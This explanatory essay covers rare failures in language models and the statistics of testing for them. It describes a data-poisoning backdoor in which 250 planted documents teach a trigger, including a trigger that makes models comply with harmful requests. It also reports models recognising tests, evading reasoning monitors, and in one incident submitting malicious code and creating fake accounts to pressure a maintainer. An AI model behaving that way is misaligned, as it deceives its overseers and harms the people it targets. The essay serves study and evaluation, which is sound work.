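GPT-4o was in both tests, so progress in AI cannot explain why its loss nearly disappeared. More likely, many of the original "errors" were reasonable readings of unclear questions. The new test could still have missed a small effect, because one changed answer among 117 moves the score by almost a point. A second model used as an auditor also disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many of the clauses, but its selection led to the same conclusion.

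In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues looked for sentences that would mislead a reasoning model on any problem. They had GPT-4o add text to mathematics problems until DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, then gave the altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a more expensive reasoning model. Of the 574 problems that misled V3, 114 also misled R1. After checking by hand which additions left a problem's meaning unchanged, the researchers chose three for further tests: some advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175.

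On 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because it gives the model three chances to fail. With an error rate of 1.5% per attempt, three independent attempts would include at least one error 4.4% of the time, even if the sentences had no effect.

The results for single sentences are more informative. The question about 175 doubled R1's errors, and the savings advice multiplied them by 1.7. The remark about cats left them unchanged, despite the abstract's claim that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. All of these multipliers are uncertain because only three or four errors are expected per pass through the 225 problems.

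One example suggests how the misleading question works. R1 correctly answered 61 to a geometry problem. With the question about 175 attached, its answer grew from about 2,300 tokens to 16,400, and its reasoning contradicted itself. It finally answered 175, citing the suggestion in the prompt as a reason. Across the test, 28% of R1's answers became more than 1.5 times as long, although the length of a reasoning model's answer also varies a lot between runs on the same prompt.

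Longer distractions lowered scores more in a later test. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of text to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. Models attended more to the distracting text when they answered wrongly, and accuracy fell as their reasoning got longer. Agents with tools did better than models without them on clean inputs but worse on noisy ones, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to agents relying too much on what the tools return.

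The headline drop of up to 80% depends on the use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model with the largest drop, the ordinary average of the 11 scores falls by about 45%. Gemini's ordinary average still drops from 80 to 57.

The look-alike text may also have made some questions ambiguous. Lee and colleagues checked that it did not help solve the problem, but a careful reader might still take it into account. They discarded only 2.7% of their data, while GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the clauses in the mathematics test. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the losses with random documents.

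Training can reduce the problem. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model both for correct answers and for identifying the useful information in its reasoning, its score with random documents rose from 35.7 to 55.5. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it only to 38.1.

More capable models generally resist distraction better. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of up to 41 points for small open models on mathematics problems with distractors. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested a related change, adding unnecessary steps to a chain of reasoning or leaving steps out. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude 4.5 models had almost the same accuracy as before, while GPT-4o-mini lost four points when the chain contained extra steps.

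In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by between −2.1 and +0.3 points, but the paper argues that these averages hide changes in the answers to individual questions. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out, as they did when server load altered answers to the GSM8K problems. Some answers change even when the same prompt is run again, so changed answers indicate a trigger only if they are more common than in these repeat runs.

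### Tokens that the model hardly ever met

Some single tokens in a model's vocabulary can trigger errors. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary before the model's training begins. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A string that is common in the text used to build the tokenizer therefore gets its own token, even if it almost never appears in the model's training text.

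The most famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The merging also left fragments in that vocabulary, such as "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs alone but was an intermediate step towards the username "TheNitromeFan".

A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding mainly when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, depending on the training settings. When a user later enters that token, the model receives an embedding it was never trained to use. It may produce garbled text or be unable to repeat the token.

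Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this into an automatic detection method. They look for tokens with unusually small input embeddings. This sign is unavailable in models that use the same embeddings for input and output, so there they look for embeddings that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

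For the open model OLMo, researchers could compare the signs of bad tokens with the actual training data, and the two matched closely. Prompting the model with all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 bad ones, and testing only the 2% with the strongest signs found 175 of them.

Every model examined had such tokens, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The main causes were a large vocabulary and a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer came from the same data as the model, had only 10 confirmed tokens. GPT-J 6B, which used GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200.

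A new tokenizer removes the old bad tokens but can introduce others. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens they had identified in open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o's new vocabulary had its own bad tokens, including strings from Chinese advertisements and a character that seemed to make the model stop writing. Some candidate tokens triggered errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models.

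Recent models still have suspicious tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists 9,819 candidates in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, or 4.9% of its vocabulary, and about 6,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or 3.9%. The method flags every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average. If the scores were normally distributed, about 2.3% of tokens would be flagged even if nothing were wrong, so a flagged token is not necessarily faulty. The lowest-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS-120B are reserved entries that correspond to no text and should not come up in ordinary use.

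The Qwen candidates could cause more trouble because they include the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". If those tokens really were undertrained, Thai speakers could trigger errors with everyday sentences that an English-speaking tester would never write. Researchers are still working on repairs. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens, without changing the model's parameters.

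A small amount of text can create such a fault. Land and Bartolo traced several undertrained tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to a single document in the tokenizer's data, which repeated a long nonsense word to show the maximum length of a variable name.

### Triggers planted in the training data

An attacker can exploit the influence of a few documents. A backdoor is a hidden error, planted on purpose, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. Language models learn from vast amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

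Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to teach the models a harmless, easily measured backdoor that would make them write gibberish after a particular phrase.

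The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

The way average loss works makes this result less surprising. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't counter what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Learning the backdoor slightly reduces the loss on those documents without increasing it on other text. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

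A second set of experiments used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Similar phrases did not set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried one would have seen nothing unusual.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had too few cases to explain why the rates differed. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models then complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

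The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison a current frontier model. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a commercial model goes through much more training after the first stage. Still, the results undermine the idea that a larger training set alone protects a model.

### Chance, adversaries and more capable models

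The kinds of trigger differ in how users are likely to meet them and in how much better models help.

| Trigger | How it usually arises | What happens in larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and wording | By chance | Smaller effect in some leading models |
| Irrelevant text | By chance, or from an attacker | Better resistance, but look-alike text misled even strong 2025 models |
| Undertrained tokens | By chance, though an attacker can exploit them | Depends mostly on the tokenizer and its data |
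| Shortcuts and underspecification | By chance | Higher accuracy under unusual conditions, but seeds still matter |
| Poisoned documents | From an attacker | No improvement between 600 million and 13 billion parameters |

Greater capability seems to help most with variations that are common in real text. More capable models have learned from more formats and irrelevant remarks, so fewer such inputs are unfamiliar. Capability helps less when training provided no useful evidence about an input, such as an unused token or a secret phrase. High average ability also doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand an attacker. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to strange strategies that ordinary players can learn.

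Triggers also differ in how much they lower the per-input success rate, p_x. An undertrained token or a successful backdoor can lower it almost to zero, as on the failing inputs of System B. The sentences added to mathematics problems only made R1's errors somewhat more frequent. A single test can expose a strong trigger if someone tries the right input, but confirming a weak one takes many runs with and without it.

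Past traffic shows roughly how often users will meet an accidental trigger, but it is much less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker chooses when to use a backdoor trigger. A backdoor phrase might be absent from a billion ordinary requests and then appear in thousands in a single day. Searching for the phrase in advance may not help, since cryptographers have shown how to build some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

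## Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Testers who don't know what triggers a model's failures can still run it on a random sample of real requests and count how often it fails. This works well for common failures, but finding rare ones requires an enormous number of tests. Even that many tests without a failure can mislead if they resemble each other, differ from real use, or are recognizable to the model as tests.

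### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n requests independently from the operational profile, run each one once and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n independent tests produce no failures, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for small medical trials. For more than about 30 tests, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended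 it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day could still have 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But a system that failed on 0.1% of requests would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty, so a clean result doesn't firmly rule out that rate. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

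Testers need three million clean results to bring the limit down to one in a million, and three billion for one in a billion.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Aviation has long had requirements this strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

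Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing ten copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would shorten it to 114 years, but flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even these times are too short for a good estimate of the failure rate, because they allow for only one failure. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the system about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the one-in-a-billion target.

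They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. The expected time to the first failure in testing is

R · K · t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the allowed probability of failure. With a tenth of a second per test and the same target as before, the times are:

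| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli doubted that this exception would help much in practice. A flight-control system takes at least ten inputs a second, and testers can't change that. Slower systems usually do more computation for each input, so they take longer to test. A person or a program must also check every answer.

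Language models are easier to test in large numbers than flight computers, because a provider can run thousands of requests at the same time. At one cent per request, the three million tests needed to support a failure-rate limit of one in a million would cost $30,000. Checking the answers would be much harder. At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic checker would be faster, but if it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, running more tests will not reveal those failures.

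Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed the same shift when they looked back at their earlier work. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was increasingly whether to trust the test equipment and the method of checking answers. Many people had also wrongly cited them as saying that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but they had never given a fixed limit. How much testing is feasible depends on the system, the budget and the method. For example, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models by sampling more heavily where failures are likely.

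Some engineers instead took this work to mean that if nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate, regulators are right to certify software based on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini replied that good practice doesn't guarantee such a rate, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They would rather have regulators admit that their confidence is limited. Regulators could then refuse the system, or openly accept a less strict requirement as a political decision about risk. This seems right, since a requirement that nobody can check misleads the public about what is known.

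### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian statistics can also include other evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor with no prior knowledge at all. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

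t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. The assessor would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion. A similar calculation works for separate requests. After 3,000 clean tests, an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put the chance that the next 3,000 requests all succeed at about 50%. The chance of getting through a day of ten million requests without a failure would be 0.03%.

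Prior knowledge can raise these figures, but only if it is very strong. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini show that the assessor must practically believe the claim before the test begins, because 1,000 hours without a failure hardly change the estimate.

A developer's record rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in ten projects out of ten, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that it will work on the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%. Even that figure holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones. Assessors usually have less evidence about a trained model, because engineers cannot examine its design as they would ordinary code.

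Assessors can also make matters worse by choosing a prior that looks cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". According to the paper, priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results, and treating the 95% upper limit as the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. For example, a hospital that has used a new procedure on 30 patients without a death would have to assume a death rate of 10%, and might stay with an older procedure that kills 5% of patients.

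Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor be cautious without inventing a full prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The method then gives the worst result produced by any prior that agrees with those beliefs.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the number of tests required depends on the prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before testing. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the system will handle the next 46 requests correctly. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate and left the rest unspecified. Supporting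 the same claim then took between 39,000 and 47,000 tests without a failure, depending on the ranges. The first result therefore depended mostly on details of the prior that an assessor might not be able to defend.

A single failure doubles the number of tests required under the original prior, to 9,229 in total, and raises it to between 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative priors. With some other ranges, no number of later successes is enough. Salako and Muhammad still think demonstrating extremely high reliability is often infeasible. Prior evidence can make up for some of the missing tests, but the conclusion then depends heavily on that evidence.

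### Why repairing the failures found is slow

Testing is normally also meant to find faults so that developers can remove them. How much this helps depends on how the failures are distributed across faults. Suppose a system has 1,000 separate faults, each causing a failure on one input in a million, for a total failure rate of 0.1%. Running 1,000 tests will find one fault on average, and repairing it will prevent only one in 1,000 of the failures. If a single fault caused all the failures, 1,000 tests would have a 63% chance of finding it, and repairing it would prevent them all.

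Developers would have to run about 690,000 tests and repair every fault they found to halve the failure rate of the system with 1,000 faults. They would need about seven million tests to reduce the rate to one failure in a million.

Real software usually has a mixture of common and rare faults, and the common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system in which each improvement in reliability took more testing than the one before. After 40 failures and repairs, the system's estimated average time between failures was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times the new average.

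Butler and Finelli found the same pattern in an experiment with six small programs. In one of them, the first three stages of repair cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.26%, and the next three only cut it to 0.08%. They estimated that even if each program kept improving at its average rate until it met the aviation target, which is a generous assumption, finding the last bug alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

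These calculations assume that every repair works and breaks nothing else. That is harder to establish for a trained model. A programmer who corrects a leap-year rule knows which dates the change affects, whereas a developer who retrains a model on a failing prompt may change its answers to unrelated prompts. Strictly speaking, the earlier clean tests were tests of a different model. Salako and Muhammad recall an earlier finding that, after a fault is repaired, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

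### Estimating what remains unseen

The failures that testers do find can help them estimate how much they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Good presented it in terms of animal species. If a naturalist catches n butterflies, for example, how likely is the next one to belong to a species not yet caught? The Good-Turing estimate is

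N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of species that the naturalist has caught exactly once. In testing, the faults take the place of species, and the estimate gives the probability that the next input will trigger a fault nobody has seen.

The formula works because faults seen once are usually about as rare as faults not yet seen. If a fault affects a share q of inputs, the probability of seeing it exactly once in n tests is nq(1 − q)^(n−1). On average, the fault therefore adds q(1 − q)^(n−1) to N₁/n and q(1 − q)^n to the unseen failure rate. These amounts are almost the same when q is small.

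Suppose that 100,000 tests of a system produce 100 failures. If two faults caused 50 failures each, then N₁ is zero, and repairing those two faults should remove nearly all the failures. If instead 90 faults appeared once each and five appeared twice, the estimated rate of unseen failures would be 90 in 100,000. The developers could repair every fault they had found and still have 90% of the original failure rate. The system with 1,000 equally rare faults would be expected to produce roughly this second set of results.

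An estimate of zero remaining faults does not prove that there are none, and the rule of three still limits what testers can claim. Testers must also decide whether two failures have the same cause, which is difficult in a neural network. If they wrongly group several faults together, they will underestimate how many faults are still hidden.

### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each test gives new information. Running the same 300 prompts ten times each produces 3,000 results, but if the model is perfectly consistent, like System B, the last 2,700 add nothing. If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 1%, rather than the 0.1% that the rule of three would give for 3,000 independent tests. Similarly, 3,000 questions written from 30 templates may give little more information than 30 questions if the model tends to pass or fail all the questions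 from a template together.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modeled dependence between test results by adding one number to the usual calculation, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If that probability is 1, every test repeats the first result. A system that fails with probability one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether it took ten tests or ten million.

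Even a small chance that test results are correlated can matter. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who used the conservative method and thought there was a 5% chance that results were positively correlated. At first, clean tests raised the assessor's confidence almost as quickly as independent tests would. As the clean tests continued, confidence levelled off and then fell towards zero, because a defect in the testing had become a better explanation for such a long run without failures than a good system. For instance, the tests might all be too easy, or the checker might be missing the failures.

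This result describes the worst case that the assessor cannot rule out, and most people's actual confidence would not collapse in this way. The collapse also disappears if the system might have no faults, as their second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows for a simple nuclear protection system. But Salako and Zhao don't think a driverless car's software can be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same is true of a language model. Beyond some point, developers of such systems would learn more from checking the tests than from running more of them.

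### Tests unlike real use

Even independent tests can mislead if testers draw them from the wrong distribution. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of real use but only one in 10,000 test inputs. A run of 3,000 tests has a 74% chance of including no such request. The testers would then report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

If testers know that their tests are missing a kind of request, they can add examples of it and weight the results by its share of real use. They can't do this for a kind that nobody has thought of, or for conditions that a test laboratory doesn't reproduce, such as the heavy load behind the garbled text in Zhipu's coding models. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there was no general way to use a program's measured reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another.

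The kinds of requests a model receives can also change after testing. If a company puts a model trained and tested for customer service into a coding tool, the clean test results are weak evidence of how reliable the model will be there.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test itself helps determine whether a failure appears, and running more tests will only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it detects a test.

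AI companies now look for signs that a model knows it is being tested, and report them in system cards, the safety test reports they publish with new models. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more of these signs than earlier models had shown. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

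The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) shows how hard test results can be to interpret. In one of the institute's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Recognition does not seem to explain everything, since telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use if it believes its actions have no consequences.

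### How many miles a driverless car must drive

Developers of driverless cars have a very large amount of real-world evidence. The usual argument about the cars' safety starts from the rule of three. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. In a well-known study, the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate.

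Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, compared with 476 million for one who was 10% sure. The evidence for such a belief would have to come from somewhere other than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest separate safety systems that stop the car when something goes wrong and are simple enough for ordinary verification as a possible source.

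The required mileage increases sharply if fatalities occur. RAND's method requires about five billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Cars exactly that safe would have about 43 fatal events over that distance. With that many, the conservative method would require 79 billion miles, even with the 90% prior belief.

The calculations also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles, and the company then releases new software. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no less safe. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs another 170 million. Moving the car to a new city has the same effect. Since developers update their software often, they may never collect enough miles with any one version.

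Simulation is much faster than road testing. By 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million real miles and more than 10 billion simulated ones. But simulation only shows how a car handles the situations engineers thought to include, as they modelled them.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car with no safety operator on board passed a stopped bus. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA concluded from this mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

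The total mileage is weak evidence of how well the cars handle school buses, because only a small share of those miles can have included a stopped one. A car might fail in this situation fairly often and still have a very good overall record.

An email from NHTSA to Waymo cites 19 further incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would sometimes drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its arm. A test that checked only whether the car braked for the bus would have missed this fault.

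The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The board is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and similar ones there, including one two days later. Both dates were after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the update in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also try to establish what caused the incidents. The repair may have been incomplete, or several different faults may each lead a car to pass a bus.

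The update may still have made a difference. The later period lasted most of a year, and if the cars met more school buses during it, there could be more incidents even at a lower rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based partly on NHTSA's filing. This is also weak evidence, because schools close for part of that period and not every violation leads to a citation.

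Neither claim includes the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to apply the rule of three. If the cars handled 3,000 such encounters without a violation, and the encounters were independent and typical, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be one in 1,000.

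## Estimating failure rates too small to count

By the rule of three, testers need three million runs without a failure to support the claim that a system fails at most once in a million runs. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs. Some researchers test a system under conditions where it fails often, then calculate how often those failures would occur in real use. Others measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate from the nearest misses.

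### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A model that always fails on one prompt in 100,000 (an extreme version of System B) has the same failure rate as a model that fails on every prompt once in 100,000 attempts (an extreme version of System A). Testers can estimate System A's failure rate by studying the many answers it might give to a single prompt, but for System B they have to work out how much of real use consists of failing prompts.

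Researchers usually study one of these problems at a time. For rare inputs, they set the temperature to zero, so that each prompt has one answer, and estimate the share of prompts on which the model fails. For rare outputs, they fix the prompt x and estimate 1 − p_x, the probability that a randomly sampled answer is a failure. A low failure probability for one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts, because the model may fail often on a prompt that nobody tried.

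### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can help with both problems. Testers oversample the cases where failures are likely, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose that 1% of a system's requests involve dates before 1900, and that the system fails on one in 1,000 of these and on nothing else. Its failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests would probably find no failures. If testers instead use old dates in half of the 10,000 tests, they can expect five failures. Old dates are 50 times as common in these tests as in real use, so each failure counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Random testing would need about 500,000 tests to find five failures.

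In general, if P(x) is the probability of input x in real use and Q(x) is its probability in the tests, then

failure rate = E_Q[F(x) · P(x) / Q(x)]

where F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise, and E_Q is the average over the test inputs. The formula is correct for any Q that includes every failing input, but a poor choice of Q makes the result erratic. Suppose the system also fails on one in 50,000 requests with modern dates, which raises its true failure rate to about three in 100,000. The 5,000 modern-date tests have only a 10% chance of finding such a failure. Nine times out of ten, the testers will still expect to report about one in 100,000, a third of the true rate. In the remaining cases, a single modern-date failure, with a weight of 1.98, will usually make the estimate about seven times too high. The average over many repetitions is right, but almost any single estimate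 is wrong.

### Estimating the share of failing inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formalizes the rare-input problem as low-probability estimation. The estimator receives a model, an exact description of how inputs are drawn, and a rule that classifies each output as a failure or not. It must estimate the probability of failure when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

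The researchers tested four methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The prompts were random tokens drawn from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular target token as its next one. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and distribution. They selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost always have found no failures.

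Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled tokens more often if they tended to raise the target's score, treating each position in the prompt separately, and worked better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured prompts with a high score for the target. It worked better on the larger models, probably because their output depends more on combinations of tokens.

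The other methods did not involve searching for a failing prompt. The better of them recorded the model's final internal state on each sampled prompt and split it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined each prompt's first part with every other prompt's second part, which turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated failure rate was the fraction of these that would produce the target token. This estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent as well as uncorrelated. The method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than both importance sampling methods.

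### Estimates that need no failing example

Wu and Hilton still argue for methods of this second kind, because importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no failing input. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the outputs look random, so the probability of that string is easy to estimate as one in 2^256.

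*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, makes the case more fully. It gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all active at once. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which can be calculated without ever observing the catastrophic behavior. This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the features always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

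The Alignment Research Center is particularly concerned about an AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a possible test. Such a system would presumably misjudge its situation occasionally, but perhaps too rarely for any search to find the mistakes. An estimate based on the model's internal workings might still show that it was more likely to behave harmfully than a harmless model. This would require a program that reliably recognises harmful behaviour, which the center says it does not yet know how to build. The center also says its approach had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

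The center has since had a clearer success, though on much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random parameters. They described the distribution of inputs mathematically and calculated approximately how each layer would change it. With about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%. At that level, random testing is worse than guessing zero. But the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Training adds structure that the calculation does not account for, and Wu and colleagues leave that problem open.

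### Scoring the estimates

To compare such methods, researchers need a measure of error that works for very small probabilities. Squared error does not, because it treats an estimate of one in 100,000 as nearly perfect even if the truth is one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss depends only on their ratio. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so underestimates cost more. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know.

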